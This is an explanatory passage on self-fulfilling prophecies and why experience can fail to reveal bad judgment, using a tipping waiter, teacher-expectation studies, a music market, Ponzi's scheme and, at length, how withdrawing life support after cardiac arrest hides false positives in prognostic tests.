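In a formal model that combined these factors, people became overconfident in poor judgment and stayed that way under a wide range of conditions. The model doesn't show how common those conditions are, because that depends on how people's jobs actually work. But it does explain how a sincere expert with a long record could have no skill.

### The waiter who predicts tips

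Einhorn and Hogarth's 1981 review also describes a waiter in a busy restaurant who believes he can tell which customers will leave generous tips, and who serves those customers better. Unlike the manager, he sees the outcome for every customer. If better service brings bigger tips, the tips will confirm his predictions.

Suppose a waiter serves 100 tables a week and expects generous tips from 50 of them, but cannot actually tell who will tip well. He gives those 50 tables good service and the others bad service. Any table will tip generously 60% of the time if he serves it well and 30% of the time if he serves it badly. He therefore counts 30 generous tips from the tables he favoured and 15 from the others. The favoured tables tipped generously twice as often, and the same will happen next week.

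If he could tell which customers would tip generously and service made no difference, he might see exactly the same results. The table gives the share of generous tips under three possible explanations. He observes only the first two columns of figures.

| What affects tips | Expected generous, served well | Expected stingy, served badly | Expected generous, served badly | Expected stingy, served well |
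|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the service | 60% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Only the customer | 60% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Both | 60% | 30% | 30% | 40% |

From ten more years of tips, he would learn the 60% and 30% rates more precisely, but not which row he is in. To find that out, he has to go against his predictions, which he never does. Einhorn and Hogarth suggest that he give poor service to some customers he expects to be generous, and good service to some he expects to be stingy.

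They think he might reasonably refuse. The experiment would help him learn, but if his judgment is accurate, it could reduce this week's income. They doubt that people who understood the problem would choose to learn. Kenneth Hammond, another psychologist whose work they review, had made a related point about learning in general, that the most powerful methods involve experiments and are also the ones people are least able to use.

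The conflict is real but may be mild for this waiter. Suppose he swaps the service at ten tables of each kind. If only the service matters, he loses three generous tips from one group and gains three from the other. If only the customer matters, the swap changes nothing. He loses money only if the customers he expects to be generous also respond more to good service, in which case he loses three generous tips and gains one.

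He could also serve his favourites as usual and give twenty "stingy" tables good service. On average, he would get 12 generous tips from those twenty tables if only the service matters and 6 if only the customer does. Getting 12 would favour the first explanation over the second by about 47 to 1. The test would mainly require extra effort, although in a busy restaurant he might have less time for other tables. A lender running the same kind of test would have to lend at low interest rates to people it expected to default, which is much harder to justify.

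Real tips may depend on service less than the example requires. Lynn (2003) concluded that tips are only weakly related to service quality. If good service raised the chance of a generous tip only from 43% to 47%, the waiter would get about two extra generous tips from every fifty tables he favoured, and chance would usually hide the difference. A large gap between those tables and the others would then be some evidence that he can read people. But Lynn also found that servers can increase their tips through any of fourteen specific behaviours. A waiter who did these things only at the tables he favoured could still fulfil his own predictions, even if nobody would call the difference better service.

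Einhorn called situations like this one "outcome-irrelevant learning structures". Good outcomes keep occurring, but they don't show whether the judgment was good, and someone who misunderstands the situation may learn the wrong thing from them.

### Kind and wicked environments

Hogarth later placed these situations in a broader classification of learning environments, which he introduced with the example of the typhoid physician. Feedback in a kind environment is accurate and plentiful and links outcomes to the right judgments, while feedback in a wicked one is poor, misleading or missing. He argued that accurate intuition requires kind environments, so a person's confidence in a hunch matters less than where it came from.

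Hogarth and colleagues made this more exact by separating the setting where a person learns how things go together from the setting where they use what they have learned to predict or choose. An environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches, apart from random error, and wicked if it differs systematically. For example, the manager's low scorers may be missing from the learning setting, or the pool of applicants may have changed since he learned to trust the test. He may even be relying on something that has no bearing on performance, such as how applicants look. Self-fulfilling prophecies involve wicked environments because the person's own action has altered the sample they learn from.

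Hogarth and colleagues point out that people can predict worse in a kind environment with a lot of random noise than in some wicked ones. The two kinds of environment differ in how much more experience helps. Noise averages out, so a weather forecaster with a thousand days of experience knows more than one with ten. In a wicked environment, the mismatch between people's experience and what they are trying to predict is systematic, so it stays the same size however many cases they see. People rarely correct for it, because they assume by default that the future will match their past experience.

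Whether an environment is wicked also depends on what the person wants to know, though the labels can hide this. Experience lets the waiter predict very well how much he will earn from his favoured tables next week, as long as he keeps serving them in the same way. It misleads him only about whether he can read customers, or how tips would change if he treated everyone alike. The manager with the useless test can likewise predict quite well that nine in ten of his mentored hires will succeed, but he goes wrong when he uses that figure to decide whether to pay for the test.

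Wicked environments can preserve unwarranted pessimism as well as unwarranted confidence. Hogarth and colleagues describe the "hot stove" effect, in which a bad early experience makes people avoid an option, so they never find out that it was better than it looked. For example, a manager who drops a new procedure after it causes trouble in the first week never learns how it would have gone later. Unlike the waiter, who keeps getting outcomes that fit his mistaken belief, the manager stays mistaken because there are no further outcomes to learn from.

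If the environment is at fault, one remedy is to build a better one. Hogarth and Soyer let people watch a simulated process produce one outcome after another, and the participants then gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. They were also confident, in this case with good reason. But someone has to understand a process before simulating it. A restaurant simulator would need to include the effect of service on tips, which the waiter doesn't know.

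### Knowing about one's influence without allowing for it

Reminding the waiter that customers respond to how he treats them may not be enough to correct his view of them. In 1986 the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Edward Jones reported experiments in which people could hardly overlook their own influence. Each participant asked another person political questions and signalled whether that person should read out a prepared liberal answer or a prepared conservative one. Participants still tended to treat the answers they had chosen as a sign of what the other person really believed.

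This differs from an ordinary process mistake because Gilbert and Jones's participants knew the relevant fact but gave it too little weight. The setting was artificial, and the participants had little other information about the stranger they had to judge. But the correction is harder for the waiter. He would need to know how much his service affects tips and subtract that amount, whereas the participants only had to remember that the answers were not the reader's own.

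Einhorn and Hogarth argue that understanding how a task works does not necessarily lead people to learn from it, and that some who understand it may decide that learning isn't worth what they would have to give up. Telling a police captain that sending more officers to an area leads to more recorded crime there would therefore help, but she might accept this, look at her figures again and still feel that her crime-prediction software had found something.

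### The Oak School experiment

How badly this failure misleads people depends on the strength of self-fulfilment, *s*, which is how often acting on a prediction produces an outcome that would not otherwise have happened. More evidence about this comes from schools than from anywhere else.

Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson published the most famous study in 1968. They gave the children at an elementary school, which they called Oak School, a nonverbal intelligence test and told the teachers it could identify pupils who were about to "bloom". They then picked about 20% of the children at random and told each teacher which of them were in her class. Eight months later they tested everyone again. Across the school, the chosen children had gained about 12 IQ points on average and the others about 8.

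A teacher who watched only her supposed bloomers would have seen them improve, as the test had predicted, by 12 points. But the other children, about whom nobody had predicted anything, gained about two-thirds as much. The remaining third was the treatment effect, which could be measured only by comparing the two groups.

Critics doubted even that third. Nearly all of the difference came from the two youngest grades, and the educational psychologist Robert Thorndike, who reviewed the book in the year it appeared, argued that the test did not work properly for children of that age. Some first-grade classes had average reasoning scores so low that they would normally indicate severe disability, although these were ordinary pupils. Large gains from such unreliable starting scores are weak evidence of real improvement. This is a serious objection to the experiment, but the broader claim no longer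 depends on that experiment.

Biggs cites a later meta-analysis, which pooled the results of experiments that also used IQ tests. The effect was largest when researchers raised teachers' expectations at the start of the school year, probably because the teachers had not yet formed their own view of the children. Even then it was modest, with a standardised difference (the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores) of 0.32. About 63% of the children whose teachers were led to expect more of them scored above the midpoint of the other group, compared with 50% if there had been no effect.

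### From effect sizes to the strength of self-fulfilment

These effect sizes give rough values of *s*. Suppose a teacher predicts that a pupil will score above the usual midpoint, as half of pupils would anyway. If high expectations raise that share to 63%, they have lifted about a quarter of the pupils who would otherwise have fallen short, so *s* is about 0.25. This assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that high expectations never hold a child back. The last column of the table applies the earlier comparison between a good source, whose predicted outcomes would have happened anyway 90% of the time, and a poor one, for which the figure is 30%.

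| Evidence that Biggs cites | Standardised difference | Share above the usual midpoint | Approximate *s* | Ten straight hits favour the good source by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo for pain, patients know they may be getting a placebo | 0.27 | 61% | 0.21 | about 1,400 to 1 |
| Teachers' expectations, planted early in the year | 0.32 | 63% | 0.25 | about 780 to 1 |
| Placebo for pain, people believe it is a real painkiller | 0.85 | 80% | 0.60 | about 18 to 1 |
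| Instructors' expectations in the Israeli army | 0.86 | 81% | 0.61 | about 16 to 1 |

In an ordinary classroom, most of a useless test's errors would still be visible. A teacher who trusted it would soon meet pupils who failed to bloom, so a good run of predictions would still be strong evidence for the test. In the army, the same run would be much weaker evidence. The value of *s* also depends on what someone predicts. If the teacher predicts that a pupil will finish in the top fifth, the effect of 0.32 gives an *s* of only about 0.13, because it is harder to raise a child that far.

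Biggs argues that such experiments set a lower limit on the power of belief. The Oak School results were widely reported, and teachers in later studies may well have become suspicious when psychologists arrived with a list of exceptional children. The placebo effect is about three times as large when people really believe they have received a painkiller, which supports his argument. He also cites an operation for angina, a kind of chest pain, that at first seemed impressively successful. Later comparisons with sham surgery showed that the operation had no physical benefit, and the sham surgery relieved less pain than the operation had when enthusiastic surgeons first performed it. Those surgeons' belief in the operation had helped to cause the improvement they saw in their patients.

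Self-fulfilling prophecies can also be much stronger for some people than the average suggests. In a large study of Michigan schools, teachers' expectations had a modest effect on pupils overall, but a much larger one on pupils from poorer families and especially on Black pupils. For Black pupils, moving from the lowest expectation to the highest predicted a standardised difference of 1.35, enough to raise a grade from C to B+. This figure compares two extremes, so it can't be compared directly with the figures in the table. But it suggests that a teacher's record may be good evidence about only some of her pupils.

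Other people can also keep a prediction coming true. Biggs retells the sociologist William Foote Whyte's observation of a street gang that bowled together. A member's rank in the gang predicted how well he bowled, although some low-ranking members bowled skilfully when they were alone. If one of them started to do well in front of the others, they deliberately put him off. Nobody has measured *s* for this group, but it must have been high. The members could have discovered their mistake by watching a low-ranking friend practise alone, but they had good reasons not to want to know.

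### Why teachers' expectations usually come true

Experiments like Oak School measure what happens when a teacher's expectation is false. They can't show how often teachers form false expectations on their own, because the researchers supplied the false ones. The effect could be strong and still matter little if teachers were nearly always right about their pupils.

Researchers study real expectations by recording how well pupils have been doing, asking their teacher what she expects of them, and later recording their results. If two pupils had done equally well but the teacher expected more from one, her expectation may have caused any later gap between them. Part of the gap might instead reflect something she knew that the earlier marks didn't show, for instance that one pupil had just recovered from a long illness. The Michigan study accounted for many such possibilities, and Biggs finds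 its estimates convincing.

In a 2005 review of this research, the psychologists Lee Jussim and Kent Harber concluded that teachers' expectations predict pupils' results mostly because the expectations are accurate, and that self-fulfilling prophecies in classrooms are real but typically small. Biggs reports that teachers' expectations usually agree with objective measures such as earlier test scores. In the Michigan data, teachers expected less of Black pupils and of pupils from poorer families only to the extent that those pupils had been getting lower results.

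The effects of teachers' expectations seem to fade from year to year. This counts against the possibility that the earlier results were usually themselves the product of earlier expectations. A child whose first teacher thought him slow might have fallen behind, and every later teacher who thought the same would then be "accurate" about him, but if this were common, the effects should build up over time. The studies also cover only American schools in recent decades, when open racism was becoming unacceptable among teachers. Biggs doubts that researchers would have found the same thing in Michigan in the 1950s, and Merton was writing about a time before that.

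If a teacher's predictions about her pupils come true, the most likely reason is that she knows them well. But she may not be able to tell this from her own experience, because a perceptive teacher and one who was fooled by a random list would both remember children who did as well as expected. Finding out which kind of teacher is more common took data on thousands of pupils, including their earlier test scores.

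### False popularity in a music market

Teachers act on their expectations one pupil at a time, but in a market each person's reaction to a belief becomes evidence for the next person, so a false belief might become true more easily. Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts tested this in an experiment published in 2008. In their online music market, 12,207 people could listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Visitors could see how many times other people had downloaded each song. Partway through, the researchers inverted these counts for some visitors, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular and vice versa.

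The false ranking led people to download previously unpopular songs more and previously popular songs less. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs started at the bottom and gradually climbed back.

The likely reason is that people heard the songs. The ranking influenced which ones they tried, but a visitor who tried an excellent song could tell it was good, and her download moved it up a little for the next visitor. For songs of middling quality, the differences were probably too small to overcome the ranking. Self-fulfilment was therefore weakest for the songs that the false ranking had misplaced most unfairly, where correction matters most. This is encouraging, but it depends on people being able to try the thing for themselves, and a depositor queuing outside a bank cannot quickly check whether it is solvent.

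The inverted market also had fewer downloads overall. In principle, this was a sign that the ranking was wrong, since visitors who followed it to weak songs often didn't download them. But someone who ran the site and saw only the inverted market would have had no reason to think the total was low. Salganik and Watts could tell because they had markets with accurate figures for comparison.

### The credibility feedback loop

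In a market, trust in a ranking grows because many people respond to it. One person's trust in a source can also grow through repeated use, which King and Mertens call a credibility feedback loop. The person relies on a prediction, helps to make it true, takes its truth as a sign that the source is good, and relies on the source more next time. They call the error in the third step a retrospective process mistake, because the person treats earlier successes as independent support when their own actions may have produced them.

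The waiter's case shows how such a loop can grow stronger. Suppose he judges customers by their shoes, which have nothing to do with how they tip. In his first week he only half believes in the method and serves everyone almost alike. That week, 48% of the tables with good shoes tip generously, compared with 42% of the others. Encouraged, he takes a little more trouble over customers with good shoes and a little less over the rest, and the figures move to 54% and 36%. After another round they reach 60% and 30%. He is making the same predictions as before and acting on them more forcefully, but to him it looks as if he is getting better at predicting tips from shoes.

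His growing trust also makes his evidence worse. The harder he works for the customers he favours, the higher *s* becomes and the less he can learn about his judgment from each generous tip. A large gap between the groups would have been good evidence of his judgment at the start, when he served everyone almost alike. By the time he sees a large gap and is most impressed by it, it is very weak evidence.

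Charles Ponzi's investors went through something similar with real money. In Boston, Ponzi promised them a 50% profit in 45 days, which he said he would make by buying postal reply coupons in countries where they were cheap and exchanging them in the United States. The plan could not have worked, and he never tried to carry it out. In January 1920, seventeen investors gave him about a hundred dollars each. More people invested over the following month, which gave him enough cash to pay the first investors what he had promised. They told their friends and often reinvested. The amount invested quadrupled every month, and in July about twenty thousand people gave him money.

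These investors had checked the record directly, by waiting for the payment and counting it. Every payment seemed to confirm that the coupon trade was profitable, but the money came from other people who also believed in the trade. Biggs gives a good reason to think the belief was sincere. After the authorities began to investigate and Ponzi stopped taking deposits, he kept redeeming existing certificates, yet most investors left their money with him. The scheme ended some weeks later because a newspaper discovered that he had once been arrested for fraud. That information came from outside the record of payments, which had been perfect until then.

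Investors trusted Ponzi because of an absurd story about coupons, and his payments made it more believable. King and Mertens stress that a credibility feedback loop can strengthen whatever first made a person rely on a prediction, including prejudice. Someone who expects little of a group, treats its members accordingly and gets little in return will feel that experience has confirmed the prejudice.

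Tipping is a real but rather mixed example. In an interview with Cornell Alumni Magazine, Michael Lynn recalled a Florida restaurant that in 1999 added an automatic gratuity to a Black couple's bill but not to the bill of the white couple at the next table. When the Black couple complained, the manager told them that Black people don't tip. Lynn later studied the question and found that Black customers in the United States do tip less than white customers on average. He attributed a little of the difference to income and education, and thought Black customers might sometimes tip less because they had received poorer service.

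Since tips depend only weakly on service, poorer service probably explains a small part of the gap. But a waiter who serves Black customers badly can't tell from their tips how much of the gap in his own restaurant comes from poorer service, and an average wouldn't tell him much about the people at a particular table. The manager in Florida could learn even less, because he added the gratuity to the bill and the couple had no chance to show him what they would have left.

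## Prognosis after cardiac arrest, where the patient's death confirms the test

In intensive care, acting on a prediction can prevent anyone from finding out that it was wrong. When a person's heart stops, the brain goes without oxygen. Nine in ten cardiac arrests kill immediately, and most people whom doctors resuscitate are in a coma at first, while doctors try to work out how badly their brains are damaged.

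*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2022) describes an invented 62-year-old patient called Hans. Over a few days, his test results suggest severe brain damage. His doctors expect that he will never regain consciousness, or that he will live on with little awareness and an extremely poor quality of life. They and his family decide together to withdraw life support, and Hans dies.

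Researchers sort outcomes into good and poor. Poor outcomes usually include death, a vegetative state and other lasting disorders of consciousness, and some studies add severe disability. Hans's death therefore makes his prognosis true, even if he would have recovered with continued treatment.

Withdrawal of life support is the main cause of death among these patients after the first 24 hours. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* (2023), a study of German patients, reports that almost all deaths from brain injury came after doctors withdrew support. Doctors also limited treatment early for about a third of the patients whose prognosis was still indeterminate.

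### Only the hopeful mistakes come to light

Doctors call a test result positive when it points to severe damage. If the result is negative and they continue treatment, they see whether the patient recovers, and so whether the hopeful prognosis was wrong. If the result is positive and they withdraw support, the patient dies whether or not the result was right.

This gives doctors a lopsided experience of their own mistakes. They see the patients for whom they were too hopeful, some of whom survive in a condition that they and their families would never have accepted, but they don't see how the patients for whom they were too pessimistic would have recovered, because those patients died. Mertens and colleagues worry that this makes doctors' predictions more pessimistic over time, though they infer this risk from the asymmetry and have not measured a trend. They also mention an opposite effect.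 When treatment continues despite a poor prognosis and the patient recovers, his doctors become much more careful about withdrawing treatment, at least for a while.

Researchers can't learn from a correct hopeless prognosis either. Hans's record would look the same whether he was going to die anyway or would have walked out of the hospital had treatment continued. Mertens and colleagues therefore count operative prophecies like this one as self-fulfilling. The medical ethicist Dominic Wilkinson instead called these prognoses "self-reinforcing" because they "increase the probability of an outcome occurring that had some chance of occurring otherwise". If a patient has a 10% chance of recovering with treatment, withdrawing it raises the chance of a poor outcome from 90% to 100%. Wilkinson's term fits the bedside decision well, since doctors usually act on a prognosis that is probably right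 but may be wrong.

But if a patient was certain to die, withdrawal did not raise the probability of death. On a strict reading, Wilkinson's account leaves this patient out, although researchers learn as little from his death as from any other. One could reply that nobody knew he was certain to die, so withdrawal did raise the probability as far as his doctors could judge. The two accounts then mostly pick out the same patients, but they still differ about what makes a case self-fulfilling. Wilkinson asks how much the prognosis raised the chance of death, which matters most to the patient, while Mertens and colleagues ask whether the prognosis actually brought about the predicted outcome, which determines whether anyone can learn from the case.

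### A thousand patients

Suppose doctors test 1,000 comatose patients, 400 of whom would recover if treated. The test wrongly flags 20 of those 400 as hopeless and correctly flags 300 of the other 600. The false positive rate is calculated only among the patients who would recover, so it is 20 in 400, or 5%.

If doctors withdraw support from everyone the test flags, all 320 die. The hospital then records 380 recoveries, none among flagged patients, so the recorded false positive rate is 0%. If half of the 20 flagged patients who would recover with support keep it, perhaps because their families insist, those ten recover and the recorded rate is 10 in 390, or about 2.6%.

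| Wrongly flagged patients who lose support | Recorded recoveries | Flagged patients among them | Recorded false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the 20 | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| 10 | 390 | 10 | 2.6% |
| 16 | 384 | 4 | 1.0% |
| All 20 | 380 | 0 | 0% |

Ordinarily, finding no errors among 380 recoveries would be good evidence that the true rate is below 1%. Here the true rate is 5%.

Flagging 320 patients by lottery would also produce a recorded false positive rate of 0%, because the roughly 128 who would otherwise have recovered would all die after life support was withdrawn.

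The patients the test did not flag still provide some information. With the real test, 380 of these 680 patients recover (56%), compared with about 272 (40%) with the lottery. A researcher who knew that 400 of the 1,000 would have recovered with treatment could tell the test from the lottery, and could work out that 20 recoveries were missing with the real test. But she would need to know the overall recovery rate very precisely, because an error of two percentage points would equal 20 patients.

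A family usually wants to know the chance that a flagged patient would recover if treatment continued, which is different from the false positive rate. In this example, that chance is 20 in 320, or about 6%. If doctors withdrew support from every flagged patient, both figures would appear as zero in the records.

### How old errors get into new tests

Researchers keep developing new tests because the existing ones are imperfect. Mertens and colleagues describe three ways the hidden errors of one test can distort research on the next.

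Suppose researchers are evaluating a test based on EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and they keep its results from the treating doctors. The doctors rely on an older test, which gives a false positive by wrongly predicting that a patient won't recover. They withdraw life support and the patient dies. The death seems to confirm the new test if it made the same mistake, but if it correctly predicted recovery, the researchers record an error. Blinding the doctors stops the new test's predictions from fulfilling themselves, but not the old test's, so a new test can score well by repeating the old one's mistakes. Mertens and colleagues therefore advise researchers to judge a new test against an estimate of the old test's false positives that accounts for the withdrawal of life support.

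In many studies the doctors aren't blinded. Mertens and colleagues cite a review in which only 9 of 73 studies reported keeping the results from the treating doctors. The new equipment may stand beside the patient's bed, and the treating doctor may also be one of the researchers. If she suspects that a certain EEG pattern is a bad sign, she may be more willing to withdraw support from patients who show it, and their deaths will then support her suspicion.

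But blinding doctors to an EEG can conflict with good care, because the EEG might reveal epileptic activity they could treat. Mertens and colleagues advise researchers to drop a patient from the study once the treating doctors use the research data, or at least to report that the doctors used it. Dropping these patients keeps the data cleaner but may make the remaining patients less typical, because doctors are more likely to ask for an extra test when the usual ones leave them unsure.

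Once doctors routinely use a new test to decide whether to withdraw life support, its false positives also become hidden, because patients who might have recovered die after the withdrawal. Hospitals collect thousands of test results paired with outcomes, and developers may use them to train the next version by machine learning. The training data then includes these false positives, recorded as correct predictions.

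### How often the nerve test is wrong

How much this matters depends on how many false positives the established tests really produce. The best-known dispute is about the somatosensory evoked potential. In this test, doctors send small electrical pulses into a nerve at the wrist and check whether a signal reaches the surface of the brain. If none arrives on either side, they usually take this as very strong evidence of a poor outcome. *Targeted Temperature Management and Multimodality Monitoring of Comatose Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (2018), a review, reports one good outcome among 432 patients who had no response and had not undergone therapeutic cooling.

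Amorim and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating the False Positive Rate of Absent Somatosensory Evoked Potentials*, tried to correct such figures for withdrawal of life support. They gathered 35 studies in which 2,133 patients took the test. The response was absent in 594 patients, and 14 of them (2.4%) had good outcomes. For patients with an absent response, they could estimate the rate of withdrawal in only 14 of the studies. The average was 80% and the median was 100%, so in at least half of those studies doctors withdrew life support from every such patient.

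If doctors withdrew life support from 80% of the 594 patients, about 119 stayed on it. Only these patients could recover, and 14 of them did, or about 12%. If the others would have done equally well with continued treatment, about 12% of the whole group would have recovered.

Amorim and colleagues' statistical model gave an adjusted false positive rate of 7.7% (95% confidence interval 4% to 13%). The rough calculation instead gives a flagged patient's chance of recovery, so the two figures needn't match. Both methods have to extrapolate from a few observed recoveries to a much larger group whose recoveries nobody could have observed.

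The estimate is probably too high, because patients who keep support are likely to differ from those who lose it. Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, asked 36 Dutch intensive care doctors to decide whether to continue treatment in 25 hypothetical cases. The patient's age, values, frailty and expected heart and lung impairment afterwards all mattered a great deal. The cases weren't specifically about cardiac arrest, but if doctors choose the same way after cardiac arrest, younger and fitter patients will keep support more often, and they would also have recovered more often than the rest.

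The estimate also depends heavily on those 14 recoveries, each of which stands for about five in the rough calculation. Rothstein (2019) disputed all 14 in *SSEP retains its value as predictor of poor outcome following cardiac arrest*. In three cases, the researchers who first reported them later found the recordings too noisy to interpret. Another patient had tried to hang himself, and his neck injury might have blocked the signal before it reached his brain. Rothstein also suggests that some patients may have been severely cold without anyone noticing, and the response disappears when body temperature falls to between 20 and 25 °C. He argues that the false positive rate approaches zero once such problems are removed.

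His objection to the three noisy recordings is strong, and dropping them lowers the rough figure from 12% to about 9%. Several of his other objections are only that the original reports leave out details, which doesn't show the recordings were wrong.

He also examined only the surprising cases. The other 580 patients with an absent response had poor outcomes, and some of their recordings may have been just as noisy. Rothstein cites a study in which five specialists agreed only moderately about whether the response was present. If doctors misread a noisy recording and withdrew support, the patient died as expected, and nobody had much reason to look at the recording again. So even if Rothstein is right about how well the test can work when experts read the recordings, its error rate could be higher in ordinary hospitals.

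Rothstein also cites two large reviews that found no false positives in the first week, but both include the caveat that withdrawal may have biased their results. The 7.7% figure is too uncertain to serve as an estimate of the true rate. It is useful mainly as a warning that the true rate could be several per cent even when the recorded rate is near zero.

### Patients who kept life support

Researchers can get better evidence by following patients who keep life support despite bad test results. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues did this at eight German hospitals with patients who were still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest (*Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, 2026). They excluded 39 patients whose life support was withdrawn within four weeks and lost track of nine others, leaving 101. A year later, 33 had a good outcome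 and 68 a poor one, including 43 who had died.

The table shows how many of the patients who recovered had a bad result on each test, using each patient's last result in each period. Not every patient was given every test.

| Bad result | In the first week | Within two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| No pupil or corneal reflexes | 5 of 29 (17%) | 1 of 33 (3%) |
| Highly abnormal EEG | 2 of 19 (11%) | 0 of 20 |
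| Absent nerve response | 0 of 16 | 0 of 20 |
| High level of a protein that damaged nerve cells release | 0 of 32 | 0 of 33 |

In the first week, 24 patients had absent eye reflexes, and five of them later recovered well. If doctors had withdrawn support from all 24 at that point, those five would have died and the test would have appeared perfectly accurate.

Combining tests worked better. By the end of the second week, 16 patients had at least two bad results, and none of them had a good outcome. Goetze and colleagues point to a Korean registry and an Italian study whose doctors did not withdraw support. In both, no patient who recovered had any of the recommended pairs of bad results. These results are the best reason to think that doctors who wait and combine several tests are seldom badly wrong.

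The German study was small. It found no errors among 20 recoveries, but the true false positive rate could still be as high as 17%, so the study can't rule out the 7.7% estimate for the nerve test. Only three of the patients tested within two weeks had an absent nerve response. The response was absent in 48% of the 39 excluded patients, compared with 7% of those who kept support and did poorly. The study therefore provides the least evidence about patients with the worst test results, who are the most likely to lose support.

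Goetze and colleagues tried to fill this gap by comparing the excluded patients with the others. On every test, the excluded patients' results were at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly, and differed from those of patients who recovered. A statistical model built on the 101 patients gave 27 of the 30 excluded patients with complete data at least a 90% chance of a poor outcome.

This is weaker evidence than it appears. Doctors probably withdrew life support partly because of these test results, so the patients who lost it would have had bad results whether or not the tests were right. The model also has to assume that very bad results mean the same thing as the slightly less bad results of patients who kept life support. Goetze and colleagues acknowledge that their argument assumes the link between tests and outcomes reflects biology and not treatment. The comparison does make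 it less likely that doctors were making the cruder mistake of withdrawing life support from patients who looked likely to recover.

The doctors in this study also knew the test results, which may have influenced later decisions about care. Mertens and colleagues are optimistic about research from other countries where withdrawal is rare, but they warn that some hospitals there have fewer resources or make less effort to resuscitate. A patient who could have recovered with better care might die in such a hospital, and his death would seem to confirm a test result that predicted a poor outcome.

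Some patients need more time to wake. *Distinct Trajectories of Consciousness Recovery During Targeted Temperature Management* (2026) describes a group of late awakeners, who made up 12.9% of the patients studied. During the first 48 hours, doctors could not tell them apart from patients who never woke. According to *Differentiating Late Awakeners from Non-Awakeners in Comatose Cardiac Arrest Survivors* (2026), 74.3% of late awakeners had good brain function after six months. That figure covers only people who woke, so it isn't the chance of recovery for someone still in a coma. But if doctors had withdrawn life support after two days, some of these patients would have died, and their deaths would have seemed to confirm the prognosis.

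### Matched patients and autopsies

Another approach is to match each patient who lost support with a similar patient who kept it, and to use the second patient's outcome to estimate what would have happened to the first. This works only if similar patients receive different treatment, as they do after severe head injuries. *Ethical Considerations Involving Timing of Decision to Withdraw Life-Sustaining Therapy* (Kusterbeck, 2025) reports on a study of 155,639 American patients. Of these, 32,385 had life support withdrawn, half of them within 46.4 hours. One of the strongest predictors of whether a patient lost support was how often the hospital withdrew it in general. A patient who lost support at one hospital may therefore have a close match who kept it at another.

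That study predicted withdrawal of life support, so its results don't show how many patients would have recovered if support had continued. A matched comparison could estimate this, but its accuracy would depend on how well the database describes the patients. Doctors and families notice things that no one records, such as how a patient was coping before the injury. If the patients who stayed on life support were healthier in these unrecorded ways, the comparison would exaggerate how many of the others could have recovered.

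Rothstein and colleagues directly examined the brains of ten patients who had died after cardiac arrest. All seven whose nerve response had been absent had widespread tissue death in the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer. Rothstein concludes that no living nerve cells remained there that could have responded to the signal. In another series of eleven patients, everyone with moderate to severe damage to the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, had lost the response.

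This evidence is useful because it doesn't rely on the death as proof of the prognosis. If the brain was largely destroyed, the patient was not going to recover, whatever the doctors decided. But these studies are tiny and include only patients who died, so they would miss any patient who lost the response and then woke up. The thalamus finding shows only that badly damaged patients lost the response. Ruling out false positives would require showing that everyone who loses the response has damage too severe for recovery. Some of the damage may also have occurred between the test and the death.

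### What guidelines advise

European and American guidelines mainly address the problem by telling doctors to wait and to use more than one test. European guidance from 2021 and international guidance from 2023 recommend waiting at least 72 hours before making a prognosis, and then combining a physical examination with EEG, nerve tests, blood markers and brain scans. Goetze and colleagues followed both in their 2026 study. American guidance on lasting disorders of consciousness advises doctors not to assume during the first 28 days that every patient will do poorly. For bleeding in the brain, the American Heart Association and American Stroke Association advise against withdrawing support within the first 48 hours.

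*Fever management with or without a temperature control device* (2025), a clinical trial protocol, shows how researchers apply the European recommendations. Doctors are not allowed to withdraw life support because they expect a poor outcome until the formal assessment at 72 hours. An outside physician who doesn't know which treatment the patient received makes the prognosis but gives no advice about withdrawal. This separates the prediction from the decision, although the treating doctors may still act on the prognosis.

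In *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest*, Rajajee, Muehlschlegel and colleagues (2023) rated a study at high risk of bias from self-fulfilling prophecy if it put no restrictions on withdrawal of life support and doctors were probably using the test under study. They rated the risk as moderate if the researchers delayed withdrawal for at least 72 hours or kept the test results from the doctors. It makes sense that neither precaution was enough for a low rating, because doctors who can't see the new test may still withdraw support because of an old one.

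Waiting reduces mistakes, as the German figures for eye reflexes show, but a wrong decision on the fifth day is as hard to detect as one on the second. Requiring two bad results helps less if one cause can produce both. Sedatives, for example, can interfere with several tests at once. One patient in the German study had absent eye reflexes and a highly abnormal EEG in the first week, but neither problem remained by the second week, and the patient recovered.

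Researchers developed the intracerebral haemorrhage score to help clinicians describe how serious a brain bleed is, and they explicitly discouraged its use for prognosis at the bedside. The neurologist Nina Massad told Kusterbeck that doctors use it that way anyway. In her team's data on 12,426 stroke patients, higher scores went with more withdrawals of life support. Patients with worse bleeds get higher scores, which must explain some of that link, so the data don't show how often the score itself changed a decision. The anaesthesiologist May Hua was more sceptical about the influence of numbers. She said intensive care scores often put the risk of death at 80% or 90%, and that this doesn't really change whether a family wants to stop treatment.

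### Why doctors withdraw support anyway

None of these problems shows that withdrawing support from Hans was wrong. The only direct way to check his prognosis would have been to keep treating him, perhaps leaving him alive for years in a condition he would have hated. *Bias in research on neuroprognostication*, from the Dutch university hospital Radboudumc, explains that clinicians regard self-fulfilling prophecies as unavoidable for this reason. Mertens and colleagues agree that withdrawal can be highly reasonable and that good care often requires it, even though researchers lose the chance to learn. In their view, doctors act wrongly only if they fail to acknowledge that their decision settled an outcome that had been uncertain.

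Patients' wishes also matter, whatever their odds of recovery. Someone may have refused long-term life support in advance, or may regard severe disability as worse than death. Doctors can stop treating such a patient without being certain that recovery is impossible.

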